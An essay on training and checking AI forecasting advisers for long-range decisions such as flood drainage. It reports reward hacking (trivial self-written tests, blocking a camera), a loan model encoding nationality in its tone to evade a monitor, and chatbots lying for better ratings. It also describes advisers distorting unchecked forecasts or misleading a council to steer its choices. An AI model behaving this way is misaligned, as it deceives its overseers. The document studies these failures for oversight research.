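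In the founder's case, the smallest set includes 10% but neither 80% nor 90%, because her chance is 40% when she hears nothing and repeated forecasts drift down from there. A more even-handed version includes every self-consistent answer and reports the whole range from 10% to 90%, which shows her how much depends on confidence. Somebody has to choose between the two versions in advance. The method also depends on estimating how people would react to many answers they never hear, and Heitzig acknowledges that only the report actually made will be tested.

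In Bengio and colleagues' design, the scaffold chooses which forecast to release. It can query the Predictor for the founder's chances if the released forecast were 10%, 11% and so on, and keep the forecasts that would remain accurate once released. It then selects among these by criteria that people have written and audited, such as the lowest predicted harm. The Predictor receives no training signal from this choice, in keeping with consequence-invariant training.

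If every forecast would become inaccurate once announced, the scaffold can release the one with the smallest gap between the announced and actual risk. Suppose the council builds drains only if the announced risk is above 50%. If the scaffold announces 50%, the council does nothing and the actual risk is 60%, a gap of 10 points. If it announces anything higher, the council builds the drains and the actual risk falls to 10%, a gap of more than 40 points. The rule therefore picks the forecast that leaves the town unprotected. Prioritizing harm reduction instead would get the drains built, but the scaffold would have to announce a risk above 50% when the actual risk would then be 10%.

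When any part of the system chooses a forecast for its effects, the council has delegated a small decision to it. If that choice follows a published rule, the council can at least read the rule, object to it or write its own.

### A separate forecast for each option

The council can avoid most of these problems by asking for two figures, the risk with the works (10%) and the risk without them (60%). These stay the same whatever it then decides. Even the council that builds only if the forecast risk is above 50%, for which every one-figure forecast was wrong, can get a correct answer this way. Boeken and colleagues prove that such a conditional forecast has a unique correct answer when the options cover every route by which the forecast affects the outcome. They cite the climate projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which give temperatures for several emissions scenarios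 without saying which will happen.

It is hard to account for every way a forecast can affect the outcome. If the forecast leads residents to raise their doorsteps or sell up, it changes the damage even when the council does nothing. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of a professor who asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants but not about the dishes. A forecast that she won't enjoy her lunch might lead her to order something cheap, which she then doesn't enjoy. More detailed options reduce this problem, and even a long list can be compared quickly. Hudson's method could find the best of 1,000 drainage designs in about ten comparisons by repeatedly halving the list.

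The forecast also has to separate the effect of the works from other differences between towns that have them and towns that don't. Towns with a history of flooding are more likely to build drains, so a simple comparison of towns could make drains look useless or even harmful.

### The option nobody tries

Unlike a single forecast, a set of conditional forecasts can't be fully tested. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that a decision-maker can test only the forecast for the decision it makes. An adviser can therefore distort the other forecasts without penalty to influence the choice.

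Hudson uses an example from Othman and Sandholm, as do Boeken and colleagues, and it also applies to a town council choosing between two drain designs. One design has a 50% chance of keeping the town dry in a severe storm, and the other has a 25% chance. If the adviser is honest, the council picks the better design and the adviser's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the adviser says the better design has only a 20% chance, the council picks the worse one. The adviser's forecast for the worse design is honest, and its expected penalty falls to about 0.19 because that design's outcome is easier to predict. The better design is never built, so nobody finds out that the forecast for it was false.

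The same incentive can also get the drains built. Given the true figures, the present-biased council refuses to build them. If the adviser instead says that the risk without works is 80%, the council thinks the works prevent £22.4 million of damage, counts half of that, £11.2 million, and builds. The adviser's expected penalty drops from 0.24 to 0.09. This should give a council little comfort, because the adviser steers towards the more predictable outcome, which is what the town needs only by luck.

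Othman and Sandholm proved that with one adviser, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the council picks its preferred option. All the ways around this have drawbacks.

If the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random, so that every option has some chance of being chosen, every forecast might be tested. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) explains the standard rule, which divides the forecast's score by the probability of the option that was chosen. If the council has a 1% chance of leaving the works unbuilt, the score for that option's forecast is multiplied by 100 when the council does leave them unbuilt. On average, each forecast then has the same weight however likely its option is to be chosen, so the adviser can't raise its expected score by steering the council's choice.

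The works are worth a net £6 million, so this costs an average of only £60,000 per decision. But the council must actually leave the town undrained if the draw requires it, and few councillors would want to explain that to residents after a flood. Hudson notes that people often can't commit to options they consider bad enough, and that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

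**Rewarding good outcomes.** A council could instead reward the adviser in proportion to how well things turn out. The adviser then has an incentive to recommend the best option, but not to predict its results accurately. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a bonus for accuracy solves this problem for the chosen option, as long as the bonus is too small to make a worse option attractive. The council has to specify exactly what it values, including how much the future counts. This method also gives the AI a stake in whether the town floods in 2060, and using an AI only as an adviser was supposed to avoid giving it long-run goals of this kind.

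**Comparing forecasts with frequencies.** Boeken and colleagues also propose scoring only the gap between a forecast and the actual probability, so that a correct forecast of a coin toss scores as well as a correct forecast of a near-certainty. This removes the benefit of steering towards easy questions, but estimating the gap requires at least two outcomes for each chosen option. This is feasible for storm drains in many similar towns but impossible for a single decision about one river.

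Hudson's own solution uses two or more advisers and scores each by its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Steering the council towards a predictable option improves every adviser's accuracy equally, so it raises no adviser's score. The council judges each design by the most favourable forecast any adviser gives it.

In the example of the two drainage designs, the council still picks the better design if one adviser dishonestly gives it a 20% chance of success and the other honestly gives it 50%. The dishonest adviser's expected penalty is 0.34 and the honest one's is 0.25, so the dishonest adviser loses 0.09 and its rival gains the same amount. An adviser that overstated the worse design's chance at 60% would get that design built, but would also lose to an honest rival by about 0.12.

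Hudson proves that, among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only this kind of competition can get the council both its preferred option and honest forecasts for that option, so this honesty is unlikely to arise by accident. In a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, competitive training made models more accurate and their users better off. One version also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and it worked faster than just taking away the incentive.

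The proofs assume that every adviser knows the true probabilities and tries only to maximise its score. Two copies of the same model that both aimed to get the drains built could tell the same lie, and each would score zero, just as if both had been honest. Competition removes the reward for steering towards predictability, but it protects less well against an aim the advisers already share. It also gives them only a weak incentive to be accurate about rejected options. Hudson finds that the council can strengthen that incentive by occasionally choosing at random among options it considers acceptable, without ever trying the terrible ones.

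An assessor might try to estimate what would have happened under the rejected option. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, warns against letting paid advisers influence their own evaluation. This could easily happen with drains, because years later the adviser's original report may be the best-known account of what the floods would have been like without them. Della Penna shows that honesty pays if:

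γ > D + 2Lε

Here γ is how much more an honest report earns than a dishonest one, D is what the adviser could gain from steering the decision, L is how strongly the payment depends on the evaluation, and ε is how far the adviser's own report can shift that evaluation. Raising every payment tenfold multiplies γ and L by ten but doesn't change D, so enough money can outweigh an interest in the decision. Higher pay can't make up for an assessor who relies too heavily on the adviser. If γ is 0.15 and L is 1, an ε of 0.08 makes dishonesty potentially profitable, and scaling the payments doesn't change that.

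### Forecasts for 2060

Short-range forecasters can sometimes avoid performativity, the effect of a forecast on the outcome it predicts. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid forecasts that looked only a short time ahead, before new policies could have much effect. A forecast for 2060 gives councils, insurers, builders and house-buyers decades to react, so an adviser that corrects short-sightedness faces performativity at its strongest.

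| Method | What the council hears | Main difficulty over decades |
|---|---|---|
| One self-consistent forecast | 40% | The adviser has to predict everyone's reactions until 2060 |
| Counterfactual oracle with real erasures | 60% | Hidden answers have to stay hidden until 2060 |
| Smallest self-consistent range | 30% to 60% | The adviser has to predict reactions to ranges it never announces |
| Conditional forecasts | 60% without works, 10% with them | Nobody sees what the rejected option would have done |

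Conditional forecasts seem clearly best for the council's decision, because only they show what the drains would achieve. They work best with an adviser whose training never rewarded it for what its users did next. Such an adviser may still be wrong about the rejected option, but it has no reason to err in a particular direction. Payments for accuracy are much less useful, because the outcome will be known too late to hold anyone accountable. Competition between advisers could help during training on questions that resolve quickly, although nobody has shown that the resulting honesty carries over to questions about 2060.

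Random choice may be more practical than it seems. If a government can afford to drain only 50 of 100 similar towns this decade, it could draw lots to decide which go first. Half the towns would have to wait anyway, and ordinary storms would start to test both sets of forecasts within a few years.

There can be too many conditions for an adviser to describe them all. If four successive councils each decide whether to maintain the drains, there are 16 possible scenarios, and the adviser will have to pick a few. Its choice of scenarios could influence the council's decision even if it reports every figure honestly, so the council should choose them before it sees any forecasts.

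Forecasting the riverside district's future takes more care, because that future depends on what thousands of people expect, and no council can list all their options. An adviser could still forecast the chance of decline with and without public investment. If, in one of those scenarios, either a bleak or a hopeful forecast would come true if given, the adviser should say so and leave the council to decide which future to work towards.

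## How can long-range advice be trained and checked before the outcomes arrive?

Conditional forecasts give a council the information it needs, but nobody can score a forecast about 2060 until 2060, when the councillors will have left office and the model will be long out of use. Training requires scores much earlier, because a model improves by making many guesses and having each one scored. A long-range adviser therefore has to learn from a substitute for the real outcome that is available sooner. The choice of substitute affects both the quality of the advice and what the adviser could gain by influencing people or events.

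### Forecasts that resolve within months

AI systems now forecast near-term events about as well as the best people. In September 2026, AI entrants came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest that no AI had won before, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. From May to August 2026 the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the 2026 result as a statistical tie.

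All of this evidence covers short horizons. The Cup's questions had to resolve by September. In the spring round of the team comparison, every question resolved between January and May, according to Metaculus, and a typical one was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On that benchmark, a system reaches the main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts. The human forecasts date from 2024, and *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, objects to this fixed baseline. The newer Metaculus result makes the objection less important, but it also covers a short horizon.

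Questions that resolve soon may even teach forecasters the wrong habits. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) suggests that forecasters who learn to expect slow change may do well on near events and badly on distant ones. Metaculus builds this habit into its own bots by stating in their prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. Suppose an embankment has a 4% chance of failing each year. It has about a 1% chance of failing in the next three months, but about a 75% chance of failing by 2060. A forecaster who predicts that nothing will change is therefore very likely to be right about the next three months but will probably be wrong about 2060.

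A training experiment with share prices also suggests that forecasting skill may not carry over evenly from short horizons to long ones. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a trained model with 30 billion parameters scored 56.4 on short horizons, while GLM-5.3, a model from outside the study, scored 48.9. On long horizons, GLM-5.3 scored 57.4 and the trained model 52.3.

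Near-term questions are more useful when they test whatever drives the distant outcome. Suppose one theory of rainfall predicts an average of eight severe storms in the region over the next five years, and a rival theory predicts four. Eight storms would be about 4.7 times as likely under the wetter theory, so a council that started out thinking the theories equally likely should give the wetter one a probability of 82% after seeing eight. If the theories make different predictions only after 2040, five years of storms can't distinguish them. A council should therefore ask its adviser which near-term predictions the forecast for 2060 depends on.

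### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

There are few records of people forecasting decades ahead. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about nuclear proliferation and changes to national borders over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders. Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, and it fell faster on topics where specialists had no advantage even at short range. This suggests there is little reason to trust an AI adviser's forecasts of floods in 2060 if it can't beat a well-informed amateur at forecasting next year's.

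The study is encouraging but limited. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. They also acknowledge small samples, weak measures of expertise and a rushed schedule. Even 25 years of outcomes is a weak test, because it covers only one of the ways history could have gone. The specialists' advantage grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, but disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war.

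Most other old forecasts are harder to use. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that forecasters rarely stated their confidence in numbers and most of their forecasts can't be compared with a simple baseline. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that there is no comparable record for AI.

AI may have some advantages in forecasting decades ahead. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that AI can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies because it does a week of human research in half an hour. Historical frequencies help less when change accelerates. Astral Codex Ten reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year, and a forecast for 2060 has to allow for decades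 of similar surprises.

### Checking forecasts against each other

A council can find some errors immediately by asking related questions. If the yearly risk of an event is f and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war becomes 63.4% over a century. Adding the yearly risks would wrongly give 100%, and averaging them would wrongly give 1%. Similarly, if a flood adviser gives the town a constant yearly risk of 4%, it should give about a 50% chance of at least one flood in the next 17 years. If it gives 20% instead, we can tell that at least one of its figures is wrong without waiting for a flood.

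Forecasts for different options must also be consistent with the overall forecast. Suppose the adviser puts the risk at 60% without drains and 10% with them, and thinks there is a 25% chance that the council will build them. Its overall forecast must then be 47.5%. Today's forecast should also equal the average of the forecasts the adviser expects to make next year. If the adviser expects to raise its estimate later, it already has a reason to raise it now. A council that saves the yearly reports can check whether the adviser keeps revising its forecasts in the same direction, which would suggest it is slow to use its evidence.

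Forecasts can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. An adviser that wrongly puts the yearly risk at 1% can correctly work out that this means 16% over 17 years and 29% by 2060. An adviser that always answers zero also passes the compounding test. Training on consistency alone would reward both, so consistency is better used to filter forecasts that have some other basis in evidence.

Failing the test doesn't show which figure is wrong, either. Tetlock and colleagues point out that two errors can cancel out, for instance when someone starts with too high a risk and then raises it too little for longer periods. An adviser might also have a good reason to expect the yearly risk to change, and the council can ask for that reason.

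### Scoring forecasters against other forecasters

Another substitute is to reward forecasters for predicting each other, an approach called reciprocal scoring. Two panels forecast flood damage in 2060, and each member earns more the closer they come to the other panel's median. If members expect the other panel to be looking for the right answer, their best strategy is to look for it too. The council can pay everybody this week. (Metaculus's "peer scores" are something else. They compare forecasters' accuracy after the outcome, so they still require waiting.)

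The weakness shows when one forecaster knows something the others don't. Suppose everyone expects damage of £16 million, except one forecaster who has discovered that the culverts are collapsing and expects £24 million. If the penalty is the squared distance from the other panel's median, in millions of pounds, that forecaster gets a penalty of 64 for reporting £24 million and none for reporting £16 million. This rewards the forecaster for withholding the information the council most needs.

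AI forecasters may make this worse, because models trained on similar text can share a mistake. They can also copy estimates they have seen. Good Judgment cites a finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had seen. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Copying on that scale would earn nearly full marks under reciprocal scoring. No busy market exists for one town's flood damage in 2060, so a panel of AIs would probably settle on whatever official estimate they had all read.

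### Tests on old data and invented worlds

A forecaster can also practise on past questions whose answers are now known. According to the Hindustan Times, start-ups rerun old questions by giving their AIs snapshots of the information available at the time, then learn from the mistakes. To match the 34 years from 2026 to 2060, a test would give the adviser only what people knew in 1992 and ask about 2026.

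A current model's training data covers many of the floods since 1992, so the model can draw on the answers even if the later documents are hidden. Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal experiment as removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI before asking it to forecast them. Training a model only on text from before 1992 would come close, but the model would have far less to learn from and might be a poor guide to the adviser the council actually uses. The people who write the questions also know what happened, so they will tend to ask about things that turned out to matter, which gives the model a clue that a forecaster in 1992 didn't have.

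Training on obscure events reduces the risk that a model already remembers the outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests using events that the model recalls poorly. Flood losses in small towns seem well suited to this, since models are unlikely to remember most of them. But neighbouring towns share the same storms, and all the towns share the same few decades of climate, so 10,000 towns provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent tests.

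Simulated worlds avoid leaks almost entirely and don't require waiting. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) used games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer players build empires. The researchers froze each game, gave language models a written report on the state of the world, and asked for forecasts at several distances into the future. As Astral Codex Ten notes, researchers can also reload a saved game and change one decision to see what would have happened under the rejected option. That would be a valuable test of conditional forecasts. About a year before that article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Newer models are probably better, but nobody has published how much better.

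At the shortest distance, more capable models made better forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between general ability and forecast quality. At the longest distance, the correlation was −0.42, so more capable models tended to do worse. They detected growth and projected it further, so their forecasts were badly wrong when a war or some other shock ended it.

Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal elsewhere, using numbers with no labels to say what they measured.

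| What the models forecast | Distance | Correlation between ability and forecast quality |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics that grow fast, then decline | 210 steps | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth, then a drop | 210 steps | +0.61 |
| US measles, 1928 to 1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| US measles, 1928 to 1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| US house prices from the end of 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |

The researchers chose the house prices because they knew a crash was coming, so that example exaggerates how often the reversal would happen in practice. But they used every suitable measles season, and the reversal still appeared. The reversal matters for the drains because flood damage in 2060 depends on the value of the houses that flood. Telling the models what the numbers represented helped in some cases but not reliably. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian inflation in the 1980s, it mentioned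 that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still extrapolated the trend, and its median estimates were about seven million times too high.

Yes-or-no questions can hide large differences between advisers' worst-case estimates. Suppose two advisers both give a 60% chance that damage will exceed £5 million, but one puts its one-in-ten worst case at £24 million and the other at £240 million. If the damage turns out to be £6 million, they get the same score on the yes-or-no question. Under a standard score for the worst-case figure, the penalty is a tenth of the overshoot in millions of pounds, which is 1.8 for the first adviser and 23.4 for the second. A council deciding how large to build its drains should care a great deal about that difference.

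The study used models available by spring 2026 and mostly had them answer with very little reasoning. The newest models may avoid this mistake, although the reversal in Freeciv was stronger among models that reasoned. A good record on short yes-or-no questions doesn't show that an adviser can forecast the size of a distant loss.

### How approval teaches short-sightedness

Developers can train a forecaster by scoring its accuracy, but recommending an action also requires judging what is worth doing. They commonly train this judgment through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kinds they rate highly.

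Suppose the present-biased council rates the advice. With a β of 0.5, it values building the drains now at 8 − 10 = −2 and waiting at zero, so it rates "wait" higher even if it fully believes the forecast. After many such ratings, the adviser learns to recommend waiting. It may still be able to predict the flood, but it has learned to use the council's horizon when it gives advice. The council that counts nothing after the election would teach it to ignore the flood.

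Developers could get fairly patient ratings from present-biased people by asking about decisions that are at least a year away. The same council favours the drains when it considers them a year ahead, so it would rate them favourably then too. This wouldn't help if the raters had a settled preference for the near term, or if an election ended all their interest in the future.

When raters depend on the adviser for their beliefs about the future, the adviser can earn a better rating by making the future sound better than it will be.

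### Rating advice after its consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this second weakness with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, a chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer and rated the service.

When the simulated customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. When a customer asked for a television with 8K resolution, one chatbot falsely said that two of the three models had it. The researchers then changed only the timing of the rating, so that customers rated the chatbot after learning whether the product they bought met their needs. A chatbot trained this way truthfully said that none of the televisions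 had 8K resolution.

The two kinds of training also produced very different results with 200 human participants.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning about the product, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
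| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings of the chatbots were nearly the same, although one chatbot left people much worse off. This is strong evidence that immediate satisfaction is a bad training target, even when the harm appears within minutes.

Liang and colleagues attribute the improvement to a change in who predicts the consequences. An immediate rating depends on the customer's expectations, which the chatbot has just influenced. With simulated hindsight, a separate model of the world predicts the outcome without seeing the conversation. That model may be wrong, but the chatbot can't make the predicted outcome better by misleading the customer.

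This works well when the outcome is a fact in a product table. For advice about drains, the simulator would have to predict the floods of 2060, and its predictions would be no easier to check than the adviser's own. If it underestimated rainfall, hindsight ratings would train the adviser to recommend drains that are too small. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

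Their formula for a person's welfare adds up benefits over time with a discount factor, so someone still has to decide how much the future counts, even with hindsight. A rater looking at a simulated flood may also care too little about money spent 17 years earlier. The same person who refuses to pay £10 million today might, after seeing the flood, approve of having spent £30 million to prevent £16 million of damage.

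### Approving one step at a time

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) trains an AI with a one-step horizon, meaning that rewards from later steps don't count toward the current one. The foresight comes from an *overseer*, a person or another system that judges how useful each step will be for the future. The AI gets that judgment as an immediate reward, on top of the ordinary reward for the step.

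Suppose an adviser first writes the standard that a drainage scheme has to meet, then proposes a scheme. Under ordinary training, a successful proposal also reinforces how the adviser wrote the standard, so it can learn to write one that is easy to meet. Under MONA, the reward for writing the standard depends only on how good an engineer thinks the standard is, so the adviser gains nothing at that step from making its later work easier.

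Farquhar and colleagues tested almost exactly this with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model wrote tests for software and then wrote the software. Training rewarded it for writing correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured score was high, but its software did badly on proper tests the researchers had kept back. Training with MONA gave a lower measured score but better software.

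In another environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend using only the rewritten version. The researchers set up the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to pass the nationality on through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality missed this. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality had little effect on its performance.

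The last environment was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. An agent earned a point for pushing a box into the hole, and the task ended when the camera detected this. Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera with one of the boxes and then push in both. Agents with a one-step horizon and good approval pushed in one box, as intended.

These are small tests, and the researchers designed them to make cheating possible. They told the programming model to write badly at first so that training had something to improve. The results still show that the same rewards can produce cheating or honest work, depending on whether earlier steps get credit for rewards from later ones.

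Under MONA, the overseer's approval must not depend on what actually happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgment in the loan task with the results of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the job, the hidden messages returned. They offer this as a warning about hindsight feedback, including the kind Liang and colleagues use. But MONA can't stop an adviser from flattering its overseer within a single answer, which is the problem that hindsight feedback addressed. Flattery seems the bigger risk for a council that wants one report on its drains, while a council that consults the same adviser every year has more reason to worry that it will use early reports to prepare for later ones.

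### The overseer's own horizon

An adviser trained with MONA will be only as far-sighted as the overseer who approves its steps. If that overseer is the council that ignores everything after the election, the adviser will learn to ignore what comes after the election too. Training would need a more far-sighted overseer, such as a panel of engineers or residents' representatives, and whoever chooses the panel would also be deciding how much weight the adviser gives to the future.

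Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing the approval. The most cautious is for the overseer to approve only steps that would help it complete the task itself. They expect that judging how useful a step looks, without seeing what the AI does next, will often work better. An overseer can also consult a prediction market or a research team, but either may correctly predict that a trick will earn a high score and so recommend it. A council that consults a stronger forecaster should therefore ask how many houses will flood rather than how well the scheme will score.

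In the grid, an AI with inaccurate approval needed a longer horizon of its own to do the task well. Even when the errors were quite large, some horizons were long enough for the AI to succeed and still too short for it to cheat. But a developer whose overseers can't see far ahead will have a reason to keep extending the AI's horizon until it has the long-run incentives that MONA was supposed to remove.

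MONA also gives up good plans that no overseer can understand. Farquhar and colleagues compare these to a move by AlphaGo, a Go program, that experts at first took for a mistake. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think closer monitoring is enough for those. Losing such plans seems to matter less for an adviser than for a delegate, because an elected council would already struggle to approve £10 million for a plan that nobody could explain.

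### What the adviser gains from each method

The methods also differ in what they give the adviser a reason to influence.

| What earns the reward | What the adviser could gain by influencing | Main weakness for 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on questions that resolve within months | Those events, if people act on its forecasts | May teach habits that fail over decades |
| Agreement among its own forecasts | Nothing outside its own answers | All the forecasts can be wrong |
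| Agreement with other forecasters | The other forecasters' opinions | Rewards copying |
| Accuracy on past events | Nothing, because the events are over | Leaked answers |
| The principal's approval today | The principal's opinion | Teaches the principal's own horizon |
| Approval after simulated consequences | What users decide and what follows | Depends on the simulator |
| An overseer's approval of each step (MONA) | The overseer's opinion of that step | Depends on the overseer's foresight |

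Training an adviser on past events or consistency checks fits best with a ban on feedback from deployment, because neither method rewards the adviser for changing the world. Training on simulated consequences comes closest to training a delegate. If the simulation runs to 2060, the adviser's reward depends on how the simulated town fares in 2060, and the adviser could learn to care about how the real town fares then too.

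A council can rely less on approval by splitting the work. It can use a forecaster trained on past events to estimate the damage under each option, then apply the council's published discount rate in ordinary code, so that nobody has to rate whether "build" was good advice. People would still have to judge which options deserve a forecast and whether the explanations are clear, and a short-sighted council could neglect distant options in those judgments too.

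## Does the separation last once the advice is routinely followed?

The better an adviser's record, the more often a council will follow its advice, and a council that always follows the advice has nearly delegated its decisions. Suppose the council asks every year what to do about flooding and approves the answer. After 20 years, the town has a drainage system built to one design, which no councillor wrote and few ever saw in full. From outside, the adviser and the council look like a single agent with a 20-year goal.

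Advice can have the same effect as action when people routinely follow it, even if nobody planned that effect. The essayist Gwern pointed out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that so many drivers follow apps like Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool, that the directions change the traffic for everyone, sometimes for the worse.

### A tunnel in three stages

Suppose a flood tunnel costs £30 million, in three yearly stages of £10 million, and prevents £24 million of damage, but only when it is complete. Ignoring discounting, the town would lose £6 million by building it, so an honest adviser opposes the tunnel. But if the council has already built the first stage, finishing the tunnel costs £20 million and prevents £24 million of damage, so the same adviser should recommend carrying on. After the second stage, the case for finishing is stronger still, because only £10 million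 remains to be spent.

An adviser that aimed to get the whole tunnel built would therefore need to mislead the council only once, perhaps by exaggerating the first stage's value as a storage tank. All its later advice could be true. An auditor who checked the recommendations one at a time would find one doubtful estimate followed by two sound ones.

The adviser here is comparable to a long-run agent because it picks each recommendation for its place in a plan. An adviser that answers each question separately, by a fixed standard, has no reason to exaggerate the value of the tank, so the tunnel never starts. An inspector could test for this by asking what the tank is worth on its own, while varying the future budgets described in the question. The answer shouldn't depend on whether the council could afford a tunnel afterwards.

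Answering afresh isn't enough by itself, however, because an adviser with no memory can still produce a coherent long-run plan if the council asks it every year which option leads to the least damage by 2060. A car's navigation system reaches the destination in the same way, by recalculating the route after every wrong turn. GPT-5.2's separate yearly answers produced a similar plan for savings.

It matters more whether the adviser compares the council's options or its own possible answers. An adviser that compares its own answers treats the council as something to steer, and will exaggerate the damage if that gets the drains built.

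### Asking for a plan and asking for a fact

Some researchers doubt that anyone can separate answering from acting. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe a question-answering system, or oracle, as an agent whose actions are text. It has some control over the world, though less than other agents. They argue that an oracle that minimises its future errors could gain by manipulating users into asking easier questions, in addition to having the familiar incentive to make the world easier to predict.

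The definition seems reasonable, but it doesn't settle how dangerous an oracle is, since a gauge that displays a river's height also produces numbers that people act on. The incentive matters more, and it depends on the oracle having a stake in its *future* errors. Consequence-invariant training aims to remove that stake. Genewein and colleagues themselves accept that high ability without agency is possible in theory.

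Even if an oracle is perfectly honest, asking it for a plan is riskier than asking it for a fact. "How much damage would a flood cause if we built nothing?" is a question about water and houses, but answering "Which plan is most likely to keep the town dry until 2060?" requires searching through everything anyone could do, including things done to the council. The correct answer might include announcing the cost only after the election, or signing contracts that no later council could afford to cancel.

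The plan might also give the AI more power. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI is one of its owner's most effective resources, so the best plan will tend to use it. If letting the AI run the pumps is the cheapest way to keep the town dry, an honest oracle will recommend it.

A council can still ask for plans if it keeps them short enough for its engineers to check. It can also have people write the plans and ask the oracle only about their effects. The second approach is slower and misses good ideas that people wouldn't have had, but it gives the oracle no chance to make the council's own behavior part of a plan.

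### Who really decides?

A council can keep the right to decide but lose the ability to use it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*. In their model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate's proposal. But a superior who knows too little to judge the proposal does best to approve it, because picking an alternative at random could be much worse. The subordinate then has real authority without any formal authority.

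Suppose the council would gain B from its own favourite project and αB from the AI's favourite. The AI always knows what each project would achieve, and the council learns enough to judge for itself with probability E. Leaving out the cost of that study, the council's average gain is:

E × B + (1 − E) × α × B

If B is £6 million, α is 0.8 and the council can properly examine one proposal in ten, it gains £4.92 million on average. If it handed over the decision, it would gain £4.8 million. The right to overrule the AI is therefore worth only £120,000 per decision. If the council could examine half the proposals, the right would be worth £600,000.

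According to Aghion and Tirole, superiors have less real authority when they are overloaded, when decisions are urgent, or when several of them share the power to intervene. They add that directors who wait for an annual report before looking into a company usually have to approve the report, because they have no time left to investigate. A council should therefore start its own enquiries before the AI's report arrives.

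Their main argument for giving away formal authority is that subordinates work harder to find good projects when nobody can overrule them. This argument seems much weaker for an AI, since its owner decides how much computing power the search uses. So the council has less reason to give the right to decide to an AI than to a human expert.

Formal approval is easy to keep in place, but *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that it has substance only if the approver can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation. Otherwise, approvers may take the blame for outcomes they had no real power to change. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) notes that a system can also gain real authority by choosing which options managers see and how to describe the trade-offs.

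A short-sighted council is especially likely to stop checking, because checking takes effort now and its benefits come later. A review that costs £100,000 of staff time today and prevents £150,000 of mistakes on average next year is worth doing. But a council with a β of 0.5 values those savings at £75,000 and skips the review.

A council that only lacks information can learn from its adviser and keep real authority. A present-biased council that starts approving whatever a patient adviser recommends will build, but only because it has stopped applying its own preferences. The advice then corrects its short-sightedness much as a delegate would, but without the spending limit and dismissal procedure that a formal appointment would probably include.

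### How often people follow AI advice

People often say they follow AI advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* gives a figure of 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. Following the advice didn't improve participants' well-being.

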